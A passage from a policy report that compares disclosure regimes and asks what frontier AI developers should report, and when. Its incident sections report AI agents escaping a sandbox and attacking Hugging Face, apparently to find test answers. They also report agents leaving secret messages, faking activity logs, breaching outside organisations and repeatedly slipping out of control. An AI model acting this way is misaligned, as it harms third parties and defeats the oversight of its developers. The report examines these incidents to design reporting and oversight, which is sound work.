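In *Reading between the lines and the numbers*, a peer-reviewed study of the first reports, Heldt (2019) judged that they contained little useful information. German lawmakers had wanted the figures partly to assess whether the act was working. Heldt concluded that the figures could not serve that purpose, because the act left so much room for interpretation that the reporting obligation had become hollow.

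In July 2019 the Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook two million euros for incomplete figures in its first report. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, quoted the office as saying that the missing complaints created "a distorted picture in the public". Facebook replied that the law was unclear and that it might appeal, according to DW's *Germany fines Facebook over hate speech complaints* (2019). Both had a point, because Facebook had left out a whole channel of complaints and the act had never precisely defined what networks had to count.

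Facebook was penalized for the report a year after publishing it, and by then it had published another with the same weakness. A delay that long would be much worse for an AI developer that releases several models a year.

The law firm Taylor Wessing counted 31 sets of fine proceedings that the office had opened against social networks. Later reports also included at least one new figure, the number of objections from German users, according to *Transparency reports* by the campaign group HateAid. Platforms added this figure because lawmakers amended the law in 2021 to give users a way to object and to require reporting on those objections. HateAid still thought that the platforms were failing their users.

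### A common form for European platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act provides a clearer test of a template, because the largest platforms published their twice-yearly reports for about two years without one. According to the European Commission, those reports varied widely in format, categories and the months they covered. From July 2025 the Commission required everyone to use the same machine-readable forms and reporting periods. The first reports on these forms came out in February 2026.

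Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the new reports from eight large platforms. They could check the reports unusually well because the act also requires platforms to send a record of every moderation decision to a public database. The totals in a platform's report should match its records in the database. The eight platforms sent 630 million records in the second half of 2025.

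Facebook's report nearly matched the database. It reported 172 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms of service, and the database contained 184 million. YouTube reported about 30 million actions on users' content, but the database contained about 170,000. X's report was among the best of the eight, but its database entries earned the lowest possible score for timeliness, consistency and completeness. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams at X handle the report and the database.

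The platforms also struggled to follow plain instructions. The form asks for the accuracy of automated moderation in each of the EU's 24 official languages, but only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. X covered seven, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat reported by country instead. Snapchat explained that it doesn't generally track the language of posts.

A company can often avoid answering a question on a disclosure form. YouTube supplied a link to a PDF where the form called for user numbers in a machine-readable file, and it reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, a country of 18 million people. OpenAI added an "Other" box to the European form for training data.

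Trujillo and colleagues gave the reports a respectable 3.5 to 4.7 points out of five. They did not score the earlier reports on the same scale, so exactly how much the template helped is unknown. They found that it had made the reports more uniform in structure, but many problems that earlier researchers had identified remained, largely because platforms interpreted the same terms, such as "automated" moderation, differently.

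The template may help most by exposing mistakes. Before 2026, a researcher would have had to extract figures by hand from reports with different categories and dates. Now a program can compare millions of records with a company's own totals. Trujillo and colleagues propose that software also check each file against the instructions before publication, which would have caught YouTube's link. They also want clearer definitions and a controlled way for companies to depart from the form when a question doesn't fit their service.

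### Ten years of conflict minerals filings

An American rule on minerals provides the longest record. Armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo have partly funded themselves by selling or taxing minerals, and Congress wanted companies to find out whether they were buying those minerals. Since 2014, companies that need tin, tungsten, tantalum or gold for their products have had to file a yearly disclosure with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

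The company first tries to find out which country its minerals came from, often by surveying its suppliers. If this suggests that they may have come from Congo or a neighbouring country, the company usually has to investigate further, a step known as due diligence. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has regularly reviewed representative samples of the filings.

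The share of companies that reported having determined whether their minerals came from the region rose from 30 per cent in the first year, 2014, to 49 per cent in the second, according to GAO's *Insights from Company Disclosures and Agency Actions*. Supporters of scheduled reports would hope to see this kind of improvement. Companies had built up supplier surveys and tracing programmes, and could use them again.

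Progress then nearly stopped. Supply Chain Connect's *Conflict Minerals Reporting Remains Steady* reported that the figure was 58 per cent in 2020, which GAO did not consider a significant change since 2015. The full title of GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2021) described the filings for 2020 as similar to those of previous years, and the title of a later GAO review, also called *Conflict Minerals*, did the same for 2022.

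Companies that went on to due diligence did a little better over time, but most still failed to trace their minerals:

| Filing year | Companies still unable to determine origin after due diligence |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 67% |
| 2018 | 61% |
| 2022 | 53% |

The 2015 figure comes from GAO's *SEC Conflict Minerals Rule* (2016), and the 2018 figure from FreightWaves' *GAO releases yearly report on conflict minerals regulation compliance*. GAO's estimates have a margin of error of up to ten percentage points, so the true improvement could be much larger or close to zero.

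Meanwhile, the number of companies filing conflict-mineral reports fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022, according to Kavanagh in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says*. Some companies may have merged or stopped using the minerals, but GAO found that others had simply not filed. The number of filers rose in 2023 for the first time since 2014.

Part of the plateau comes from missing information rather than reluctance to disclose. Smugglers move gold across borders and mix it with gold from elsewhere, so a company may not know where its supply came from, and more reporting cycles can't fix that.

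The rule's design also contributed. A company that discovers it has funded an armed group only has to report it, and faces no sanction for the funding. In 2017 the SEC's staff said they would not recommend enforcement against companies that left out the due diligence part of the filing. A company needs an independent audit only if it describes its products as "DRC conflict free", which rewards vagueness, much as SB 53's ban on misleading statements does.

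### British statements on modern slavery

The UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 imposed the lightest duty of the four. Companies with a turnover of at least £36 million a year must publish an annual statement on what they have done to keep slavery and human trafficking out of their business and supply chains, but they may lawfully state that they have done nothing.

The act suggests six subjects for a company's statement, including policies, risks and staff training, but doesn't require the company to address any of them. No official has the job of reading the statements. The government can ask a court to order a company to publish one, but the act sets no fine for a missing or empty statement.

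In 2019, more than three years after the duty took effect, Frank Field, Maria Miller and Elizabeth Butler-Sloss completed an independent review of the act for the government. They estimated that around 40 per cent of the companies it covered were not complying at all, and found that some others treated the statement as a box-ticking exercise. In 2020 the government agreed to make the suggested subjects compulsory, which would require new legislation. In 2021 it opened a voluntary public registry, which makes statements easier to find but does not require companies to improve them.

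Campaign groups and some investors read these statements, but they can put pressure only on companies they can embarrass or avoid. A clothing company with a public brand has much more reason to worry about these readers than a company that sells components to other manufacturers.

### Which conditions went with fuller reports

| System | Common template | Named reviewer | Penalty for incompleteness | Organised readership | Change over time |
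|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Yes | Research team | None | Researchers; business customers for some developers | Rose in 2024, mostly fell in 2025 |
| German NetzDG | List of subjects, but no common way to count | Federal Office of Justice | Fines, used against Facebook | Researchers and campaign groups | Little in the first two cycles; later gained a question |
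| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, from July 2025 | European Commission and national authorities | Fines | Researchers with a public database | More uniform, still inconsistent |
| US conflict minerals rule | Standard form with much free text | SEC; GAO reviews samples | Possible, but weakly enforced | Campaign groups and some buyers | Improved in year two, then levelled off |
| UK Modern Slavery Act | No | None | No fine | Campaign groups and some investors | Many statements missing or thin after three years |

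Five cases from different industries can't isolate the effect of any one feature. Still, fuller reports seem to have appeared most often where there was a detailed template and reviewers who read and replied to the answers. The index had both in 2024, when every company the researchers had also scored in 2023 published something new. The European platforms have a template and a regulator, and their latest reports are the most detailed under any of the four legal regimes.

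A template is not enough by itself. Minerals companies filed on a standard form for years and made little progress after 2015. GAO reads the filings diligently, but it reports to Congress on the whole sample and doesn't return weak filings to the companies. The index team, by contrast, sent every company its own score and argued with the company about individual answers. This takes a lot of work, and the 2025 edition took the team a year.

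The evidence on penalties is the weakest. Germany fined Facebook only after the second report came out, so that report can't show whether the fine worked. The British and American cases show that reports can stay thin where nobody expects a penalty, but not that a larger fine would have made them fuller, because those regimes also lacked other things.

The improvements came in steps, usually when someone changed the questions or when companies filed for the second time. None of the five cases shows reports becoming fuller year after year without outside intervention. Supporters of SB 53 might reasonably expect better reports in 2027 than in 2026, but they will probably have to change the rules if they want the improvement to continue.

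### How far this carries to AI developers

Only a handful of companies have to report on frontier AI, which is a large advantage over all the older regimes. GAO needed samples because it could not read a thousand filings closely. A small team can read every frontier framework, as researchers have shown by scoring twelve of them, and an official could telephone each company about every missing answer.

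California has not assigned anyone to read each public report and ask for more, though the attorney general can sue over a violation. Like the rules behind the early German reports, SB 53 lists subjects that reports must cover and allows fines, but it doesn't set a common way to address those subjects.

Illinois will add a reviewer when its audits begin in 2028. The EU already has a template for training data and an office to enforce it. Wan and colleagues expected the template to raise training-data scores in later editions of the index.

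The speed of AI development makes it harder to measure whether reports improve. A minerals company answers the same question about the same four metals every year, but OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra only about seven months apart. A test that was difficult for the older model may be too easy for the newer one, which gives a company an honest reason to drop it. A company may also drop a test because the result was embarrassing, and readers will struggle to tell which reason applied.

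Regulators could deal with this by fixing a small core of questions and letting the rest change. A developer that replaced a test could run both the old and the new one on at least one model, so that readers could relate the two sets of results. The index had no such overlap, so after researchers replaced more than half its questions, they could use only nine unchanged questions for a strict comparison over three years.

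Rapid releases may also give AI developers more chances to improve their reports. A platform under the Digital Services Act reports twice a year, while an AI developer may publish a release report every few months. But Meta and OpenAI used new models as occasions to disclose less, so more frequent reports won't necessarily be better.

Some gaps in a report exist because the developer doesn't know the answer. OpenAI, for example, lacks a robust way to measure autonomy. A regulator can make the company admit this every year, which is useful, but later reports will add little on autonomy until someone develops a better measurement.

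The cycle that Fung, Graham and Weil describe is also harder to start for catastrophic risk than for restaurant hygiene. Diners protect themselves when they avoid a dirty kitchen. A company that buys a coding model gains little from learning that the same model might help someone make a pathogen, because the victims would mostly be other people. IBM's customers care where its training data came from because they could be sued over it. Few customers have as much reason to care about a developer's biological tests, so the pressure for fuller safety reports has to come from officials, insurers, journalists and campaigners who act for people other than the developer and its customers.

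## What should trigger a report: the calendar, a release or an incident

Even a detailed report is little use once it is out of date. The American laws tie different reports to dates, releases and incidents, and each trigger has gaps. A report on a fixed date may describe models that the company has since replaced. A release report is never required for a model that the company keeps internal. An incident report depends on the developer noticing the incident and on the incident meeting a legal definition, and the best-known incidents of 2026 didn't meet California's.

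### How old the newest report gets

Suppose a developer publishes a report every T months, and the information in each report is L months old at publication because the report takes that long to prepare. The information is L + T months old when the next report replaces it, so its average age between reports is L + T/2 months.

The table uses a preparation time of one month. The last two columns show how much the length of tasks that AI can complete would have grown since the date the report describes, if it doubles every four months.

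| Reporting interval | Average age | Greatest age | Growth at average age | Growth at greatest age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 7 months | 13 months | 3.4 times | 9.5 times |
| 6 months | 4 months | 7 months | 2 times | 3.4 times |
| 3 months | 2.5 months | 4 months | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 1 month | 1.5 months | 2 months | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |

The four-month figure comes from recent estimates, which measure a task by how long it would take a skilled person. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) puts the doubling time at 4.2 months, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts it at roughly four. METR, which devised the measure, warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so the latest part of the trend is uncertain.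 But METR's figure for 2019 to 2025, about seven months, leads to much the same conclusion. Even at that slower rate, AI could complete tasks about 3.6 times as long by the end of a yearly cycle.

How companies use their models can change even faster. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figures. Still, if it had published a yearly report in March with the February figure, readers would have had to rely on "under 1 per cent" until the following March. Quarterly reports would have given them new figures in June and September.

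Each cut in the reporting interval helps less than the one before. Going from yearly to half-yearly reports takes three months off the average age, but going from quarterly to monthly takes off only one. With monthly reports, preparation accounts for most of the delay. Outside checking also makes reports older, because it adds to preparation time. If a reviewer needs an extra month before publication, a quarterly report is 3.5 months old on average and five months old at most.

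### Models that stay inside the company

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). SB 53 requires a release report only when a developer deploys a model to others. The law therefore does not seem to require OpenAI to publish a release report on GPT-6.1 Astra while the model remains unreleased, even if OpenAI's own staff use it every day.

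This is an inference from the law's wording. OpenAI may have published findings about the model voluntarily, and its confidential summaries to California should cover any catastrophic risk it has assessed from its internal use of the model. But it is odd that a company can avoid a public report on a model by deciding the model is too risky to release.

A release trigger can also miss a new use of an old model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) covers what a model does inside the company, whether or not customers can use it too. It focuses on "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, testing other models and maintaining the company's core systems. A developer could start using a model it already sells to generate training data for that model's successor. The model would not have changed,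 so no new release report would be due.

They suggest that developers answer questions on four subjects:

| Subject | Examples of what a developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones; scores on public tests relevant to automating AI research; the share of in-house model use that goes to internally deployed models |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do; how long they run without human steering; how much of their work on the training process a person reviews |
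| Safeguards | How the company monitors the models; whether it has tried to get a model past its own monitors; results of tests for misaligned behaviour |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; how staff can report problems; how often the company reviews its rules |

Companies would find some of these answers burdensome to give, so Charnock and colleagues pick out four to start with. A developer would say which worrying behaviours it watches for and how it plans to respond, how far its internal models differ from its public ones in relevant abilities, and which safeguards it uses internally. It would also state what proportion of changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and how. The last answer is probably the most useful because it includes a number. A fall from 90 to 40 per cent would be hard to disguise, although the company would still have to explain whether a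 quick glance counts as a review.

Developers could put these answers in a section of the system card or in a separate periodic document. The system card is more convenient, but it would probably cover only the internal work that went into the released model. The paper favors the separate document because internal use continues between releases.

Their proposal has weaknesses, several of which they acknowledge. Outsiders can't easily confirm what a company reports about models they can't use. Like a duty to disclose test results, the proposal might also discourage companies from looking too closely. The authors think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since the reports leave a written record that regulators can use later. That seems optimistic, because a written record deters a company only if someone outside can eventually find out what happened inside. The authors want more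 outside access for this reason, and they welcome a recent assessment for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

One developer has already separated its main safety report from its releases. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy it keeps alongside its legal framework, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the situation as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. That limits L to about one month, so the information in the newest report should be 2.5 to four months old on average, and at most seven.

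A Risk Report covers every model Anthropic has released. It covers an internal model only if Anthropic uses it for large-scale, fully autonomous research, or has determined that it could pose risks, from misaligned behaviour or from automating research, well above those in an earlier report.

Anthropic must explain which threats it considered, give its test results, and describe its safeguards and how well they work. It must then judge how much risk remains from each threat and overall, and whether the benefits justify that risk. If its safeguards have changed notably or it has started using a qualifying model internally since the last report, it must also discuss that decision. Without this requirement, a company on any fixed schedule could make an awkward change just after one report and leave it out of the next.

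Anthropic's policy also requires updates between Risk Reports. The company must publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks. Because the 30 days start when the company makes that determination, a slow or lenient internal assessment delays the report.

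Anthropic says it is working towards regular outside review, but its policy automatically requires one only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. A heavily redacted report on a less capable model needs no outside review unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which shares in overseeing the company, asks for one.

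When a review does take place, its written terms look fairly strong. The trust must approve the reviewer, who sees almost everything and has no financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days, including on whether the redactions were reasonable. But Anthropic sets these conditions in its own policy and can change them.

### How the public heard about the 2026 incidents

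The incidents of 2026 tested these triggers. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safety filters switched off. The models escaped the sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, apparently to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

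Other cases came out more slowly:

| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned of it | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | The victim, then the developer |
| Anthropic models break into three organisations | From April | 30 July | The developer, voluntarily |
| OpenAI agents hijack a German website | May | September | Reuters |
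| OpenAI loses control of agents more than 80 times in testing, according to California | Various | 16 November | A lawsuit by the attorney general |

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the dates of the Hugging Face attack, and the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) gives the date of OpenAI's announcement. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the earliest of the tests behind Anthropic's disclosure to April. The San Francisco news site Mission Local described the Reuters report on the German website.

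The last row needs more caution than the others. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), California said that OpenAI had admitted the figure to the attorney general's office but had disclosed a lower number publicly. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since July.

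None of these disclosures came from a scheduled report. They came quickly when an outside company noticed the attack and chose to talk about it, and slowly when none did. The formula for the age of information also gives the wait for news of an incident, which is L months if the incident happens just before the date a report describes and T + L months if it happens just after. In the Hugging Face case, the public heard about the attack within a week, while a quarterly report would have taken 2.5 months on average to reveal it.

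Quarterly reporting would have made more difference for the hijacked German website. A public report that had to list such incidents would have mentioned the hijacking by September at the latest, about when Reuters found it, and readers would not have had to depend on a reporter finding it. A schedule is most valuable for incidents like this, where the victim doesn't notice or doesn't know who was responsible, and for escapes that harm nobody outside the company.

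A scheduled report might also reveal a weakness before anyone gets hurt, while even a prompt incident report comes too late to prevent the incident. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta's office called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", given how OpenAI had set up the test. If that is right, a report on internal safeguards in the spring could have described the problem in time to fix it.

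Voluntary disclosure also lets the company decide what outsiders may examine. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's permission. Mission Local reported that OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, although the company acknowledged detecting irregularities as early as May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well it responded. They published a good deal about the agents' behavior but little about the company's performance, which a regulator would most want to know about.

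### Why California's definition left them out

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for an incident report under SB 53. Three of the law's four categories of incident clearly didn't apply, because they require a death, an injury or an actual catastrophe.

The fourth, on models that deceive their developer, is a closer call because it doesn't require an injury. The agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. But the deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. KQED described the law as excluding the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running, but OpenAI designed that test to provoke hacking, not deception of OpenAI. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion didn't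 apply, even if the state's office disagreed.

Lawmakers deliberately narrowed SB 53's definition of a reportable incident. The July 2025 draft would have required developers to report theft or unauthorised modification of a model's core code that could lead to safety risks. An amendment on 5 September 2025 added the condition that someone be hurt, the San Francisco Public Press reported. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the change as limiting certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

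New York's legislature had passed a broader bill, which would have covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", whether or not anyone had been hurt. A later amendment matched New York's law to California's and replaced this wording with the same four headings. Under the original wording, New York would probably have required a report on an attack like the one on Hugging Face once the law took effect.

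*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) distinguishes harm events, which cause injury or damage, from near misses, which could have but didn't. It also notes that there was no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. SB 53 mostly requires reports of harm events. This is awkward for a law about catastrophes, because a state that waits for harm before asking questions has missed the warning a near miss could have given.

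There are reasonable arguments for the narrow definition of a reportable incident. A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour, such as cheating, in tests. If they had to report every instance, the office would soon stop reading the reports. A broad duty to report might also penalise the companies that test most thoroughly, because they find the most to report.

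Most of these concerns could be met by checking whether the behaviour stayed within the test. A model that attacks a practice target inside a test has done what the testers wanted. If it reaches a computer that the developer doesn't own, or disables the monitoring around the test, the exercise has failed and the reason for excluding it no longer applies. An office that could sort incidents by severity could handle even the more than 80 losses of control in California's figure.

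OpenAI moved partway towards a broader law in August 2026. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it asked the state to require companies to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass an outside company's security and compromise its confidential information. That describes the Hugging Face attack well, but the proposal would not cover a model that escaped and only posted something on a public website, as another unreleased OpenAI model did that July. The text Engadget quotes would require companies to monitor for these incidents but leaves unclear whether they must report what they find.

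In September, Governor Newsom ordered officials to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. The expert recommendations that followed would widen the reporting duty and shorten the deadline to 48 hours.

A shorter deadline won't help if the developer doesn't know an incident has happened. SB 53's 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. NPR reported that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI admitted it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. A developer with poor monitoring discovers and reports fewer incidents, so it may look safer than a careful rival. A shorter deadline therefore won't do much good until developers have a duty to monitor, such as the one OpenAI proposed.

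US federal law doesn't broadly require companies to disclose dangerous model behaviour that hasn't yet caused concrete harm, according to a Reuters explainer on CNA, a Singaporean news site. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. But a frightening test result may not affect the share price, and the rule doesn't cover private companies.

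The public will learn about even a reportable incident only through the state's yearly summary, which CalMatters points out won't name the models involved. By the arithmetic above, the delay would average six months, plus the time the office takes to write the summary.

### What frequent reports cost

The main argument against more frequent reports is the work they take, and nobody seems to have a good estimate of how much that is. Charnock and colleagues didn't calculate one, but they expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and set up a process. After that, it could reuse its test results, system cards and the confidential summaries it already sends to California.

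Anthropic's experience suggests that frequent deadlines can lead to rushed tests. Its first policy called for tests of its models every three months. One round finished three days late because staff were improving their elicitation, the methods used to bring out a model's full abilities. Anthropic (2026) explains in its log of policy changes that it then extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". This explanation is plausible, even though a company has an interest in relaxing a deadline it has just missed. A rushed test can make a model look less capable than it is, and publishing a misleading result on time is worse than publishing late.

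Readers can also get through only so much text. The San Francisco Public Press counted five companies large enough for SB 53 to cover. If each published a 200-page report every quarter, about the length of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, they would produce 4,000 pages a year. Monthly reports would raise the total to 12,000 pages, and the information would be only one month newer on average. Much of the text would repeat the previous month's, so a reader could easily miss the paragraph that had changed.

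Charnock and colleagues suggest varying the length of reports instead. They draw on a 2026 proposal by Delaney and colleagues that is based on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. A large rise in capability or risk would require a full report. If little had changed, the company could mostly reaffirm its last safety case, but it would still have to list any new privileged tasks given to its models.

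Allowing a short report when little has changed would reduce paperwork a lot, but it would also give developers a reason to decide that little has changed. Britain's modern slavery statements show how easily a yearly duty becomes a formality when nobody challenges the text. A short report would need to state what the company checked before concluding that its risks were the same.

### Combining the triggers

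Since each trigger misses something different, most serious proposals use more than one.

| Scheme | Calendar | Release | Change or incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Every three months by default; confidential | Public report | Incident report within 15 days; confidential |
| Charnock and colleagues | At least every 90 days; public summary, with details for regulators or trusted outsiders | None needed | New report after any significant change in internal use |
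| Anthropic's policy | Every three to six months; public | Public analysis if the model is significantly more capable | Public analysis within 30 days of finding significantly greater risk from an internal model |
| ARI's plan | Every three months; mostly confidential | Public report | Confidential filing within four business days of a major change |

California's law uses all three triggers, but only a release reliably produces a new public account of a model's risks. People outside government therefore learn about new dangers when a company has a product to launch. The FRONTIER Act would add regular outside assessments for the largest developers, with published summaries.

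Charnock and colleagues propose the simplest of the four schemes, in which a developer reports after a significant change or after 90 days, whichever comes first. The deadline limits the damage if a developer wrongly dismisses a change as minor, because it still has to report within three months. They admit that "significant change" needs a firmer definition, and that frequent changes could tempt a developer to rush its reports.

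Anthropic's policy is more exact about what calls for an early update, but its triggers concern a model's capabilities rather than its actions. If a model whose risks Anthropic had already analysed broke into another company's systems, the policy alone would not require a public report before the next Risk Report. When this kind of incident did happen, Anthropic disclosed it voluntarily, but another company with the same policy could have waited.

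Under any of these schemes, each periodic report could also include the number of times since the last one that a model had escaped a test environment, reached an outside system without permission or disabled its monitoring. This would add little work. A company with no such incidents would have to write "none", which is a far more specific claim than most in the first reports. A developer that wrote it knowing it was false would break the ban on misleading statements.

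## Powers to demand a report between scheduled ones

A periodic report will include a count of escaped models only if someone thought to require the count in advance. An ad hoc demand, an order to report on a named matter outside the regular cycle, lets officials ask about a danger once they hear of it.

Officials can use the same power to follow up a vague answer. For example, OpenAI's Californian training-data document left open whether the company had bought or licensed its data. An official with this power could probably find out by sending one letter.

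Even a power that officials seldom use may improve the scheduled reports. A company that leaves an awkward fact out of a summary can argue that the law didn't require it to include that fact. If an official then asks about the fact directly, the company must either disclose it or clearly break the law by refusing or lying. Some companies would rather publish the fact with their own explanation before an official asks.

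But officials need some reason to ask, such as a vague passage in an earlier report, an incident, a news story or a tip from an employee. Without one, they won't know what to demand.

### What the law has to settle

Lawmakers have to choose who may demand a report and on what grounds. A specialist agency will probably write better technical questions than a prosecutor, though a prosecutor has more practice with evasive answers. If officials must already suspect a violation, they may need the information they are seeking before they can demand it. If they can ask about anything connected with public safety, a company can refuse very little. A middle course is to let officials demand whatever they need to judge whether the company is meeting its existing duties.

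The wording of the question matters at least as much. A company can answer "Describe your approach to containing models" with a paragraph from its framework, but not "How many times since 1 May has one of your models reached an outside computer without permission?" Narrow questions are also less work for companies, because staff know which records to search.

A sensible deadline depends on what the company is asked to report. A company can count the entries in an existing log within days, but a new safety test may take weeks, and rushing it can produce misleading results. A law can set a default deadline and let the company ask for more time.

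The answer may go to officials alone, to everyone, or to officials with a public summary. Publication lets outsiders judge how well the officials did their job, but a company will answer more guardedly if its rivals will read the answer.

The company also needs a way to object to an unlawful or excessive question. If an objection suspends the deadline, companies can object just to gain time. If it doesn't, a company may have to hand over information that a court later decides it could have withheld.

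### The European Commission's first requests

The EU already has such a power over providers of general-purpose AI models. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission may request the documents that the AI Act requires a provider to draw up, or "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. The AI Office may hold talks with the provider first. A scientific panel that supports the office can also prompt a request if it gives good reasons and needs the information for its own work.

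Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The maximum fine is the same as for other breaches of the act. The fine for incomplete answers matters most for thin reports, because a company can mislead officials by omitting information even if everything it writes is true. A provider may let its lawyers answer, but it remains responsible for what they write.

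Article 91 doesn't specify how long a company should get to answer a request or whether the Commission should publish the answer. It has no objection procedure of its own, so a company that thought a request unlawful would presumably have to go to the EU's courts.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself after consulting a board of member states, according to the legal text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this and request access to the model, including its source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. A company that evades questions therefore risks an evaluation as well as a fine.

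The Commission gained these enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and used them within the month. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, which must be too late because Borak had already reported them.

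According to Mondaq, the AI Office sent developers two sets of questions. One covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor joined informal talks about compliance, so it backed up an existing duty to report publicly.

The Commission did not name the recipients. A spokesman said such requests come before any formal investigation, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that some developers of advanced models received no request because they had already been in close talks with the Commission. This rewards early cooperation, but it also moves part of the oversight into talks that outsiders know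 nothing about.

On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the year's incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told journalists in Lisbon that the office wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The office also asked which models were involved. Both companies had reported incidents, as the act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

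The incident reports had arrived one at a time, and these ad hoc questions let the Commission ask for the total, which a template can't do. But Virkkunen added that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing, and a company made to search its records won't find events that nobody recorded.

It is too early to say whether the answers will be fuller than the companies' public reports. On 9 November, more than two months after the first requests, the AI Office was still analysing the replies.

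### The Commerce Department's quarterly questions

A rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in the Federal Register (2024) would have combined scheduled reports with follow-up questions. Companies would have had to notify the department's Bureau of Industry and Security every quarter if they were using more than 10^26 operations to train a model or planned to do so within six months. Anyone acquiring a very large computing cluster would have had the same duty.

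The notification itself would have contained little. Its purpose was to start an exchange in which the bureau sent questions and the company answered to a timetable:

- 30 days to answer the first questions
- 14 days to resubmit anything incomplete, as often as necessary
- 7 days to answer requests for clarification, unless the bureau granted an extension

The questions had to cover the company's training activities, the ownership and security of its model weights, and the results of its red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous or unwanted behaviour. The bureau could also ask about anything else relevant to a model's safety or to national security. A company that answered vaguely could expect follow-up questions. But under SB 53, a developer that has sent California its quarterly summary has met its obligation for the quarter, even if officials find the summary unclear.

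A company that stopped such work would still have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row. This light burden would have prevented companies from stopping their reports without notice.

The bureau estimated that the rule would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year, and that at most 15 companies were above the thresholds. If there were 15, each would have spent about 333 hours a year, or roughly two months of one person's time. This is one of the few official estimates of how much work frequent reporting takes. The bureau didn't show how it reached the figure, and an agency proposing a rule has some reason to hope that compliance will take little work.

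The bureau would have kept the answers confidential. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Chaudhry (2024) asked for broader quarterly reports and a confidential channel for employees of AI companies. The channel would have helped the bureau know what to ask.

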